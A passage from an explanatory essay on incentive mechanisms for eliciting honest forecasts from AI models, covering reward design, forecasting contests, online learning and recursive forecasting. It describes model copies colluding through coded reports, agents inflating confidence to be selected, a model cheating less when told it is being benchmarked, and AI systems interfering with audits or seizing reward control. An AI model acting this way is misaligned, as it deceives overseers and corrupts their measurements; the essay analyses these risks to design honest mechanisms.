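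During training, reward meets these conditions quite well, because it is a number that the developer can raise, lower or make negative without spending money, under rules written into the code. Bounded expense, one of the four standards on the score card, therefore hardly matters. Free riding remains a problem in another form. If ten agents all receive the final forecast's score, an agent that contributed nothing gets a high reward whenever the other nine do well, so it takes many training examples to identify which behaviour helped. Subtracting the score that the forecast would have had without the agent removes much of this noise. The agent's report can't affect the subtracted score, so the average direction of training stays the same. The developer can find that score by rerunning the team without the agent, which a sponsor of human forecasters could never do.

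Weighted payments are easier to undermine. Some versions of reinforcement learning might divide each turn's rewards by their spread before adding them up, which would cancel the weights and remove the advantage given to early forecasts.

Once training ends, the model receives no reward, so any substitute for money must be something it acts as if it values, such as being consulted again, having more computing time, or avoiding retraining. These could work in principle, since Bergemann and Välimäki observe that future payoffs take the place of monetary transfers in repeated games. But a developer can't adjust retraining in small increments and doesn't know how much the model cares about it, so the developer can't calculate what would exactly offset Alice's gain from misleading Bob. For a deployed model, relying on honest habits learned under a good training reward is safer than offering incentives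 for honesty.

### Copies of one model

The forecasters on a team are often copies of the same model. If they share one reward, or act as if they did, Alice no longer gains by bluffing Bob. But the copies can still gain together at someone else's expense, and this is easier for them because each can predict what the others will do.

Suppose an outside forecaster speaks between two copies of a model. Together, the copies are in the same position as Alice, who has two turns. Paying each forecaster its lowest gain won't stop them from bluffing, because the copy that bluffs and the copy that corrects the bluff have separate records. The first takes a small loss and the second makes a much larger gain. A developer who uses that rule has to treat all copies of a model as one forecaster.

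Pivotal payments have a different weakness, which is that copies can earn more by splitting up what they know. If the opening forecast is 50 per cent and two copies both report that an event will happen, each earns nothing, because the other's report would have been enough. But one could instead report that a code word is "heron", and the other that the event will happen if the code word is "heron". Neither report changes the forecast alone, but together they raise it to 100 per cent, so each copy earns a full bit and the sponsor pays twice for one piece of information.

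Under a shared score for the final forecast, the copies gain most from making that forecast accurate, which is what the sponsor wants, but they may still misreport in earlier rounds. The Iowa caucus-goer and the analyst described earlier each said 50 per cent forever, although together they knew who would win. Two copies in their position could use a code in which the first reports 51 per cent if the candidate won Iowa and 49 per cent if not, and the second understands. The code requires only a small misreport and leads to a perfect final forecast, but the first copy no longer reports its belief, and a human reader wouldn't know why the second had suddenly become certain. Requiring the copies to state their evidence removes the need for such a code.

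Competition also gives forecasters a reason to correct each other's distorted forecasts, which shared rewards remove. In an ordinary market, anyone who spots a distorted forecast can earn money by correcting it. But if every copy of a model has acquired the same interest in reporting 0.70 when it believes 0.60, none of them has a reason to change the figure. A forecaster built on a different model, which also believed 0.60 but lacked that interest, would expect to gain 0.01 on the Brier score by moving the forecast back to 0.60.

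## When forecasts decide which forecaster is used next

Sponsors usually use scores to decide whom to consult next, whose forecast to weight most heavily, or which version of a model to deploy. They rarely pay forecasters according to their scores, so being chosen becomes the reward. Human forecasters want to be chosen because a reputation for accuracy brings clients and income. Training might give an AI model a similar interest in being chosen. Even if it doesn't, a developer who always keeps the top-scoring model also keeps whatever behavior produced its score.

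Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report has the highest expected score. But a forecaster competing for selection must outscore its rivals, and a dishonest report may give it a better chance of doing so.

### Why "best score wins" favours exaggeration

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two forecasters predict one event, and whoever gets the better score wins a prize. The first believes the event has a 0.80 chance of happening, and the second reports 0.90. If the first reports honestly, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by its own estimate it has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Reporting 0.91 raises that chance to 80 per cent, because it then wins whenever the event happens. Under the Brier score, this exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.0121, so it expects to gain by exaggerating if the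 prize is worth more than about 0.02 points of score.

Forecasters seldom know their rivals' reports exactly, but they can estimate them. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on the data-science platform Kaggle, modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggerators can also win when no one is acting strategically. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't.

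Alice is more likely to be outscored when there are more rivals and fewer questions. Suppose there are ten independent questions like this one, and a hundred rivals who each choose 0.9 or 0.1 at random on every question. A rival outscores Alice by choosing the number closer to the outcome on at least eight of the ten. Each rival has about a 5 per cent chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. With a hundred questions, the chance that any rival outscores her falls below 1 in 500. A developer who compares many versions of a model on a few questions is therefore likely to pick an overconfident one, even if none of them forecasts strategically.

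Witkowski and colleagues prove that a selection rule must involve chance to make honesty strictly best. Without chance, and with one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, a report can have only four results: it wins either way, it loses either way, it wins only if the event happens, or it wins only if the event doesn't happen. Infinitely many reports are possible, so many of them must share the same result, and a forecaster has no reason to prefer an honest report to others with the same result.

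### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues therefore award the prize by a lottery in which a better score brings a better chance. In their mechanism, called ELF (for "event lotteries"), a forecaster with score S wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(S − average score of the others),

where n is the number of forecasters and S is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − x)². A forecaster's report affects only its own S, so an honest report gives it the best chance of winning. The same holds for a risk-averse forecaster, since there is only one prize and the forecaster either wins it or doesn't.

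In the earlier example, the forecaster that believes 0.80 has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if it reports honestly and a 49.9 per cent chance if it reports 0.91. Honesty is now better, but the lottery picks the winner almost at random.

Setting each forecaster's chance of winning to its share of the total score would be simpler, but it would bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 0.5, and its only rival is certain that the event will happen. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster wins regardless of its report. Its report therefore affects its chance of winning only if the event happens, so it gains by reporting a higher probability. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises its chance of winning from 71 to 74 per cent.

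When there are several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy however the events are related, but with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Among ten forecasters, even a perfect one would win at most 20 per cent of the time.

A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100 per cent as the number of events grows, but slowly. Frongillo and colleagues show that, with n forecasters, I-ELF needs a number of events proportional to n log n/ε² to find one within ε of the best. If all forecasters were honest, picking the top scorer would need only about log n/ε². For 100 forecasters and an ε of 0.1, that is about 46,000 events versus 460, leaving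 out constants. An ε of 0.1 is also a loose standard, since Turtel and colleagues' training improved their model's Brier score by only about 0.02.

I-ELF also needs *belief independence*: each forecaster must think that the outcome of one question, and the others' forecasts on it, carry no information about the other questions. Suppose instead that ten questions all depend on whether a recession starts, and a rival is nearly certain it will. If it does, the rival will probably win most of the lotteries. A forecaster that wants to win should therefore give extra weight to the no-recession case, where its own scores are more likely to decide the contest. Questions drawn from the same month's news are often related in this way. The designer can return to the first version of ELF, which doesn't need the assumption, but that version never becomes good at finding the best forecaster.

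Both versions require a bounded score, which rules out the log score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly honest competition can consistently favour the forecaster with the better expected log score. A designer who prefers the log score for unlikely events, as in a market scoring rule, can't use it in a contest for one prize.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the sponsor. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one standard model, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Averaging tends to pull forecasts too far towards the middle, and exaggeration offsets this. But better methods of combining forecasts correct for this pull without exaggeration, and they work best with honest reports.

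### Choosing again after every question

A service that answers questions every day has to keep choosing. In the standard model of *online learning*, N experts each forecast a series of T events. Before each outcome is known, a learner picks one expert's forecast, or a weighted average of them all, and the learner's choices depend on the experts' past losses. (A loss is a penalty between 0 and 1, such as the squared error.) The learner's *regret* is

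its own total loss − the total loss of the best single expert.

If a learner's squared errors add up to 180 over 1,000 questions and the best expert's add up to 165, the learner's regret is 15. A method is "no-regret" if regret per question shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. When experts may lie, the learner should compare itself with what the best expert believed rather than what that expert reported.

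*Multiplicative weights*, a standard no-regret method, multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − ηℓ after each question, where ℓ is the expert's loss and η is a learning rate. The chance of choosing an expert is its share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that this method rewards misreporting even when the loss is proper, because the total weight depends on the outcome. Suppose ten experts have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. One expert believes the event has a probability of 0.5, and the other nine report zero. If the event happens, those nine lose half their weight, so the first expert's share of the total rises. Its best report is therefore about 0.62, which gives it a 12.66 per cent chance of selection on the next question, compared with 12.57 per cent for an honest report.

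Freeman and colleagues fix this by changing the update to

new weight = old weight × [1 − η(own loss − weighted average loss)].

The weights then always add up to 1, so the learner never has to divide them by their total. An expert's next weight falls linearly as its own loss rises, so an expert that cares only about the next selection does best by reporting honestly. Regret is at most 2√(T ln N), which matches the best possible growth rate for losses in general.

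An expert that looks two questions ahead can still gain by lying. With two experts, a weight changes most when it is near one half. An expert that expects to beat its rival on the second question therefore prefers a middling weight after the first to the risk of a high or low one. It can reduce that risk by moving its report towards the rival's. In Freeman and colleagues' example, an expert who believes 0.70 can do better by reporting 0.699. At the fastest learning rate the method allows, its best report is about 0.694, but reporting this instead of 0.70 raises its chance of selection by only about four in a million. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether other cases offer larger gains.

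Frongillo and colleagues allow small misreports but limit their size. They study *follow the regularized leader*, a family of methods that favours experts with good records but penalises sudden or extreme concentration of weight. Under suitable conditions, any report further than a set distance from an expert's belief is worse for the expert than some other report, whatever the other experts do. The learner can therefore rely on nearly honest reports, and its regret over T rounds grows only with √T, even if experts care about being selected in many later rounds. The proof assumes that experts treat the events as independent and don't regard one another's forecasts as evidence.

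### Exact honesty for experts that look ahead

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, removed the remaining incentive to lie. They present their method as the first that is both no-regret and exactly truthful for forward-looking experts. It adapts I-ELF by handing out penalty points instead of prizes. Before each new question, the learner does the following:

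1. For every past question, it draws one expert at random.
2. It gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss on that question.
3. It adds up the points and follows the expert with the fewest, breaking ties at random.

The learner then discards the points and draws them all again before the next question. When the learner draws an expert, a perfect forecast brings that expert a penalty point half the time, and the worst possible forecast brings one three-quarters of the time. An honest forecast minimises the expected loss and therefore the chance of a penalty point.

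Truthfulness depends on drawing only one expert per past question. Once the learner has drawn an expert, nobody else can get a point for that question, so avoiding the point is worth the same to that expert whichever way the event turned out. If every expert could get a point for the same question, the outcome would affect all their totals. An expert would then care more about avoiding a point under some outcomes than under others, and would distort its report accordingly. Komiyama and colleagues prove that this version isn't truthful.

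An honest report gives an expert its best chance of selection in every later round, so honesty is best whether the expert cares about the next round, only the final round, or a mixture that changes over time. The designer doesn't need to know the expert's continuation value V, which is a major advantage with an AI model whose interest in later rounds is unknown. But V must come only from selection, and the method offers no protection if the model also wants to avoid retraining or influence events.

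The drawback is slower learning. In the table, "partial feedback" means that the learner sees only the forecast of the expert it chose. The expressions show how regret grows, omitting constants.

| What the learner sees | Regret with exact honesty | Best possible if experts are honest anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert's forecast | √(TN) log T | √(T log N) |
| Only the chosen expert's forecast | T^(2/3) N^(1/3) log T | √(TN) |

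With partial feedback, the learner picks an expert at random on a randomly chosen fraction of questions, (N/T)^(1/3), where N is the number of experts and T is the number of questions. It judges the experts only on those questions. With ten experts and 10,000 questions, that fraction is a tenth. Komiyama and colleagues point out that the learner can achieve the full-feedback rate if it can also consult a second, randomly chosen expert on every question. A company choosing among AI models would then pay for two forecasts per question instead of one.

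These guarantees provide little information about short records. For ten experts and 10,000 questions, the full-feedback expression is about 2,900. If one model beats another by 0.02 per question, the total difference is only 200. Actual regret may be far below the guarantee, but the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that the learner will find the better model in time. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any exactly truthful method must have regret that grows at least as fast as √(TN), though they haven't proved it.

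Freeman and colleagues compared an earlier lottery of this kind with their own weighting method on forecasts of American football games, using seasons of 267 games. The weighting method had about the same regret as standard multiplicative weights, while the lottery did worse, especially with many forecasters. They recommend the weighting method in practice, even for forward-looking experts, because the known gains from lying are small. That is sensible for people, but whether the advice suits models under strong optimisation pressure depends on whether training can detect gains of a few in a million, which seems unlikely when each selection is partly random.

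Komiyama and colleagues' proof also requires belief independence, and assumes that no forecast affects later questions or outcomes.

### Language models that compete for attention

Selection can also happen within a single task. In many systems of AI agents, each agent finds material and states how confident it is that the material is useful. A coordinator then passes on only the contributions with the highest stated confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this leads language models to overstate their confidence.

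Suppose an agent would miss the cutoff if it were honest but would pass it by adding d to its report. Selection is worth b to the agent, and the agent also receives a Brier score multiplied by η. Inflating is then worthwhile whenever

b > ηd².

V jumps here in the same way as it did for the forecaster whose relative owned the banquet hall, so putting more weight on the score again limits the misreport but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport.

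Zhou and colleagues tested this with six agents, built on three open-weight models, that competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. They fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with simply asking again, and 95.8 per cent of the agents that had been below the cutoff moved above it. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of these agents still moved above the cutoff.

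The models' answers also varied considerably without any incentive. When Zhou and colleagues asked again, the new confidence differed from the first by 0.185 on average. An auditor who looked at only one agent's answer to one query could easily mistake this variation for strategy.

They then tried two ways of removing the incentive. *Compensated scoring*, which follows Boutilier, subtracts the value of selection from the agent's payment, leaving only the Brier score. *Audited pivot scoring* also credits a selected agent if its material proves useful and charges it for the value of whatever it displaced, as the dynamic pivot mechanism does. Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the material in it is useful. An agent believes its material has a 0.60 chance of being useful, and a rival reports 0.70. If the agent inflates its report to 0.71, it takes the place and expects a credit of 0.60, but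 it is charged 0.70 and loses 0.0121 on the Brier score. Under compensated scoring, it would lose only the 0.0121.

In the second experiment, the agents could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every report they were allowed to make. The tool didn't mark the best one, and the model still chose which report to make.

| Payoff, with the tool available | Average gap between report and initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff |
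|---|---|---|
| Selection plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Both repairs nearly eliminated the distortion. Where the incentive to inflate remained, agents with the tool distorted their reports more than agents without it had, perhaps because the tool made the gain easier to see. Designers should therefore correct the payoffs before giving agents better ways to calculate them.

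The experiment gives only limited evidence of honesty. The tool calculated the payoffs from the agent's initial confidence, so under either repair an agent could report that confidence by picking the largest payoff in a list. The result shows that these models can follow an incentive once a tool has calculated it for them. It doesn't show whether they would work out for themselves that honesty was best, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test either repair without the tool.

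Neither repair works well if the designer misjudges the value of selection. In simulations where the designer's estimate of that value was wrong by 5 per cent, audited pivot scoring chose the same agents in the same order as honest reports would have in 46.5 per cent of cases, while compensated scoring did so in about 15 per cent. Checking whether material was useful also costs money. The designer can check a random sample and scale up the resulting payments, which preserves the average incentive, but checking only a tenth of the material made payments 15 to 30 times more variable than checking all of it.

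The guarantee of honesty assumes that agents care only about the current round. If a coordinator consults previously selected agents more often, being selected also has future value, which the payment must offset too. If the designer underestimates that value, agents near the cutoff again have a reason to inflate their forecasts.

### One prediction at a well-chosen time

In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) consider a client deciding whether to hire an election forecaster. The forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad, and wants the job either way. Before the election, the forecaster privately receives a series of clues, which point to the right result more often if the forecaster is good. The client gains 1 from hiring a good forecaster and loses 1 from hiring a bad one. It can't pay for accuracy, so it can reward the forecaster only with the job.

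A good forecaster's clues agree with each other more often, so a client who could see the clues would consider their consistency as well as their accuracy. But any forecaster can claim to have received consistent clues. Deb and colleagues prove that if the hiring rule involves no chance, the client can do no better than choose one date, ask for one prediction of the winner, and hire the forecaster only if that prediction is right. Nothing else the forecaster says affects the decision, so it does best by naming the result it thinks more likely.

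The date matters because a bad forecaster eventually catches up with a good one. In the table's example, each clue is right 80 per cent of the time for a good forecaster and 60 per cent for a bad one, and each forecaster predicts whatever most of the clues suggest.

| Clues so far | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
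| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 25.6 |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 84.6% | 15.3 |

The client should ask after five clues. Asking after 25 clues, just before the election, would mostly test whether the forecaster had paid attention. Even the best single test is weak, because about 42 per cent of the forecasters who pass it in this example are bad.

The result holds for much more general kinds of clues, as long as the event has only two outcomes. The client also doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. But when the forecaster receives many clues, a client willing to hire by lottery can do better by making the chance of hiring depend on the order in which the forecaster reports them.

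This is consistent with the proof that a strictly honest competition needs an element of chance. That proof concerns forecasters who state exact probabilities. Deb and colleagues' client asks only which outcome is more likely, so a forecaster who puts the probability of an outcome at 0.51 gives the same answer as one who puts it at 0.99.

### Choosing among models by track record

Deb and colleagues prove their result for one forecaster and one event, not for a choice among several models on many questions. Their reasoning about timing is the part that applies most easily to that choice. Before the first forecast, a developer can set a single scoring date for each question that is early enough for good models to still have an advantage. Scoring every update may reward models for how their forecasts look over time, and scoring forecasts made just before the outcome can hide differences in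 skill.

Asking for yes-or-no predictions and setting a fixed pass mark would also preserve honesty, provided the questions are independent and passing is the model's only goal. Naming the likelier outcome raises the chance of being right on each question, and so the chance of reaching any given number of correct answers. A pass mark based on the Brier score doesn't preserve honesty, because a model that has fallen behind can improve its chance of passing by giving forecasts more extreme than its beliefs. Keeping only the model with the most correct answers doesn't preserve honesty either. A model that trails the leader by one with one question left can't catch up by giving the same answer, so it has a reason to give a different one even if it thinks that answer is less likely.

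But yes-or-no predictions discard most of the information in a probability forecast. If every event on the test has less than a 50 per cent chance, all competent models will answer "no" every time and get the same score. Choosing the model with the lowest calibration error uses the stated probabilities, but it creates incentives of its own when the developer pools many forecasts into one score.

A company that can use several models at once can instead treat ELF's winning chances as shares of the next batch of questions. Honest reporting then maximises a model's expected share of that batch, though it may not be the best strategy for a model that also aims to get questions in later batches. The company doesn't have to give all its work to the winner of a lottery, but weak models keep a substantial share. With five models, ELF gives each a starting share of 20 per cent, and a difference of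 0.02 in average score between one model and the rest changes its share by only 0.4 percentage points.

The company would also have to limit how many entries each developer makes. Under ELF, every entrant starts with an equal chance, so a developer who enters three copies of one model against two rivals starts with 60 per cent of the work. Under "best score wins", the same developer could enter one version that exaggerates upwards and another that exaggerates downwards, and whichever version suited the outcomes would look skilled.

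## Scoring a forecast against the forecaster's own later forecast

Every payment and selection rule described so far needs an outcome before it can score a forecast, so a forecast about 2030 can't be scored until 2030. Developers usually avoid the wait by training on past questions, as in *Future-as-Label* (2026). But this limits how far ahead the questions can look. If a model's training data ends in January 2026, then in December 2026 its developer has at most eleven months of events that the model doesn't know about. Older models allow questions that look further ahead, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they are weaker and know less about recent trends.

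Another option is to score the forecast against something available before the outcome. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that market prices provide many intermediate targets, though thin trading and herding can distort them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learn better from prices in heavily traded markets than from final outcomes, because luck heavily influences any single outcome. Where no market exists, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests using the model's own later forecast as the target.

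Its example is a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX will fly a spacecraft to orbit and back by June. A test in February will settle part of the uncertainty. Suppose (the numbers are illustrative) that the test has an even chance of going well, and that the chance of a successful flight is 0.90 if it does and 0.30 if it doesn't. The right forecast in December is 0.60. The final outcome is a noisy estimate of that number, with a variance of 0.24. The February forecast is less noisy, with a variance of 0.09, and it arrives sooner.

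Unlike a market price, though, the February forecast comes from the model being scored. Whether this matters depends on what the model cares about.

### A chain of short forecasts

In April 2026, Arun proposed *recursive forecasting* for models that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. The system that produced polished but unreliable reasoning about a November election was meant to be such a model. It forecast well a month ahead, because its training had rewarded accuracy over that period. The proposal breaks the three-month question into steps of one month:

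| Date | What the developer asks for | What the score compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A prediction of the September answer | The September answer |
| 7 September | A prediction of the October answer | The October answer |
| 7 October | A forecast of the election | The result on 7 November |

The developer also explains the whole scheme to the model, including why an unbiased forecast is its best strategy.

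Suppose the question is whether a candidate will win. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three reports, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the model's actual beliefs about the candidate's chances when it makes each report. Backward induction (solving the last step first) shows what a myopic model should report.

In October the reward is the ordinary Brier score, −(p₃ − x)², so the best report is q₃. In September the reward is −(p₂ − p₃)². The model doesn't know p₃ yet, but it knows that p₃ will equal its October belief. Its expected reward is

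−(p₂ − average of p₃)² − variance of p₃.

Only the first term depends on p₂, so the best September report is the model's expected October belief. That expected belief is q₂, because if the model expected the coming news to raise its belief on average, it should have raised it already. The same reasoning gives q₁ as the best August report, and it works for a chain of any length.

Squared error makes the model's current belief its best report. Suppose the model thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its belief will be 0.05 next month and a 30 per cent chance that it will be 0.85. Its current belief is the probability-weighted average, 0.29. If the developer instead penalised the absolute difference between the current and later forecasts, the best report would be the median, 0.05.

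The argument also assumes that the August model can't influence the September answer. If the September model reads August's answer and the reasons for it, the August model could score higher by writing reasons that persuade its successor to repeat its number. The best version of AlphaBet removes that opportunity by starting from scratch at each date.

Arun compares the scheme to temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains earlier estimates on later ones. Written for forecasts, its update is

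p₁ ← p₁ + η[R + γp₂ − p₁],

where η is the learning rate, R is any reward received in between and γ is the discount factor. In the election example R is 0 and γ is 1. (A lower γ would pull the forecasts towards zero.) With a learning rate of 0.1, an August forecast of 0.60 followed by a September forecast of 0.70 would move to 0.61. The update changes the earlier estimate and treats the later one as fixed.

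Temporal-difference learning makes a model better at forecasting, whereas recursive forecasting is mainly meant to get honest answers from a model that can already forecast. Arun therefore hopes that expecting the rewards might be enough to make the model answer honestly, even before any training.

### A small bias at every step

Suppose the model also has a preference for optimistic reports, worth c per unit of reported probability. Under squared error, this raises its report by c/2. If c is 0.04, the October report is 0.02 too high. The September model correctly predicts that error and adds 0.02 of its own, so its report is 0.04 too high. The August model does the same, so its report is 0.06 too high. A single August forecast scored directly against the election result would have been only 0.02 too high.

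Shorter steps reward the forecaster sooner but increase this error. Weekly steps over the same three months would produce about 13 forecasts, and the first would be 0.26 too high. A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.60 would report 0.86.

Some errors enter only once. If the October forecast alone is biased upward by 0.02, the earlier forecasts predict it accurately and so are also 0.02 too high. Similarly, a lack of skill at forecasting elections directly affects only the last forecast, and the earlier forecasts inherit the same error.

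Arun notes that the bias compounds linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. The exponential growth applies to small probabilities, where each step multiplies the forecast by about 1/(1 − c), and it slows as the forecast rises. The log score can still produce the smaller distortion, at least if a unit of each score is worth the same to the model. With c at 0.04, for example, three steps raise a 1 per cent forecast to about 1.13 per cent under the log score and 7 per cent under the Brier score.

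Arun expects training to correct such biases quickly, since each one produces an error that shows up at the next forecast, but this seems optimistic for small biases. If news typically moves the forecast by 0.3 in a month, a steady drift of 0.02 is hard to detect, because it would take about 900 month-to-month comparisons for the drift to reach twice its standard error. The drift adds only 0.0004 to the model's squared error per step, while the news adds 0.09.

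### When the model counts both scores

The proof fails if the September model's objective also includes the August score. The August forecast isn't scored until the September report arrives, so the September model can still improve that score by changing its report.

Take a chain of two forecasts. The model reported 0.5 in August, and by September the news has moved its belief to 0.9. If it counts both scores, it chooses p₂ to minimise

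(p₁ − p₂)² + (p₂ − q₂)².

The September forecast's score also includes a loss from the uncertainty of the event, which p₂ doesn't affect. The best p₂ is halfway between the old report and the new belief, at 0.7. Excluding the loss from uncertainty, an honest report of 0.9 would give a total loss of 0.16, while 0.7 would give 0.04 for each forecast, or 0.08 in total. The model updates too little because a large update would increase the loss on its August forecast.

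In longer chains, the middle forecasts lag even further behind changes in the model's beliefs. In the election chain with three forecasts, a model that reported 0.5 in August and believes the probability is 0.9 from September onwards would report about 0.63 in September and 0.77 in October.

A model that plans all this in advance still gives an honest August forecast. It expects its later reports to move only part of the way towards its later beliefs, but it also expects the upward and downward moves to average out to zero. A developer who wants only the August number may therefore get what they need, but anyone who acts on the September number gets an old forecast that is only partly updated for the news. The scores also make the August forecast look better than it was, because they are based on a gap of 0.2 when the belief moved by 0.4.

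Giving the later score more weight helps, as it did with other later rewards, but doesn't solve the problem. If the September score counts nine times as much as the August one, the report rises from 0.7 to 0.86.

Chambers and Lambert prove a general result that explains why. In the schemes they consider, a forecaster reports now the full range of beliefs it might hold later. That answer is scored against its later report, and the later report is scored separately against the outcome. No scheme of this kind makes honesty strictly the best response at every stage for a forecaster that adds up both scores. A small departure from an honest later report lowers the expected second score very little but usually raises the first score in proportion to its size. In the example, moving the September report from 0.90 to 0.89 lowers the expected second score by 0.0001 and raises the first by 0.0079.

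The training code can create this problem even if the model has no foresight. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the rewards that arrive after it. The August score arrives just after the September report, so a careless implementation would credit it to that report. With a discount factor of zero, the September report's own score would have no effect because it arrives a month later, and training would teach the model to repeat its August forecast. To prevent this, the developer has to credit each score to the forecast it was computed for.

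Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, whether or not they appear in the same transcript. Forecasts made months apart can belong to the same episode if their scores are added into one total. A model that learned to seek reward over the whole episode would update too little. A model that sought only the reward credited to its current action would report its honest forecast of 0.9, provided that reward was credited correctly.

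Using a different forecaster for the September answer would also remove the incentive, as long as neither forecaster cares about the other's reward. The second forecaster would have no August score to protect. Copies of one model might not meet this condition, particularly if they have learned to help each other. Scoring every forecast directly against the outcome, as Ye and colleagues do, ensures that no score depends on a later forecast, but it requires waiting for the outcome.

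### What the chain ends in

Without a real outcome at the end, the model could report any number, provided its later reports agreed. The outcome determines the best last report, which in turn determines the best earlier ones. The chain elicits the expected value of whatever number the developer finally uses as the outcome. If a model believes an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and a 10 per cent chance of being recorded as having happened even if it doesn't happen, its best report is 0.37.

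Arun mainly worries about AI systems taking control of the rewards. A forecaster asked whether AI systems will seize power might reason that the winners would control its reward, and so give the answer they would favour. Arun suggests using the method for events that should resolve well before any takeover, or for early warning signs such as the failure of safety controls. A measurement taken just before a takeover wouldn't be enough, because the last forecaster in the chain might still expect rewards from whoever took over.

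The developer can also keep control of the rewards but measure the wrong thing. Suppose the question is which auditing technique best detects misaligned AI systems, and the developer settles it by testing them on models with flaws built in on purpose. The forecaster then earns the most reward by naming the technique that will catch those flaws, even if it would miss real ones.

Arun also warns against training another AI system to earn favourable forecasts. If a developer rewarded a system whenever the forecaster expected it to look aligned in a future audit, the system might learn to interfere with the audit. The method has two further limits. A forecast may influence the event it predicts, which is a problem for any scoring scheme, and the forecaster has to believe the developer's account of how it will be scored.

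### Whether the model believes the promise

A myopic model that expects a human to grade its answer right away has no reason to care what it will forecast later. How much doubt about the promised score the scheme can tolerate depends on what the model expects to get instead. If it expects no reward otherwise, even a small chance of the promised score makes honesty best. Arun therefore expects the method to work almost as well if the model thinks it will receive the reward only some of the time.

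Doubt does more harm if the model expects a different grader. Suppose it thinks there is a chance b that the developer will score it as promised, and otherwise expects a grader who values optimism at 0.04 per unit of probability. Its best report becomes

p = q + 0.04(1 − b)/(2b).

The report is 0.02 too high if b is 0.5 and 0.18 too high if b is 0.1. This error compounds along the chain like any other bias.

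Models have good reasons to doubt developers' promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AI systems are poorly placed to judge promises because humans control so much of what they see. Developers also routinely test models in fictional situations. *Fitness-Seekers* discusses "honest tests", in which a developer truthfully offers a model control over its own training to see what it does. The model may not believe the offer, and training against bad results may simply teach it to believe such offers less.

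What a model is told about its situation can strongly affect what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick test of cheating, not forecasting, in a single environment. But if newer models respond this strongly to such descriptions, explaining the scoring scheme could also affect their forecasts, and so could a suspicion that the explanation is false.

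Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that a company reserve special markers, called honesty tags, for statements it commits to keeping true. Only designated staff could use the tags, and filters would remove them from everyone else's messages. The company would log every use, publish a compliance report each quarter, and include records of how it had followed the policy in the training data of later models. The policy makes an exception for models that must withstand any possible input. The company may test these models with false statements inside the tags after training them not to trust the tags. Forethought presents the policy as a rough draft. A model might still suspect that the company had invented the records.

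Short steps make a promise easier to check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that developers can verifiably complete soon over ones that depend on long-term commitments. A developer can keep the promise behind an August forecast by September, and a year of monthly chains would produce a substantial record. The record has to reach the model through its training data or instructions, because a model that starts afresh at each date has no memory of the developer keeping the last promise.

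### Asking what the forecaster expects to learn

Chambers and Lambert instead tie payments to the final outcome and design them for a forecaster that plans ahead. These payments elicit both the forecaster's current probability and what it expects to learn later. Two forecasters might both say 0.5 in August, but one expects to know the answer by October and the other expects to learn nothing. This difference matters to someone deciding whether to act now or wait.

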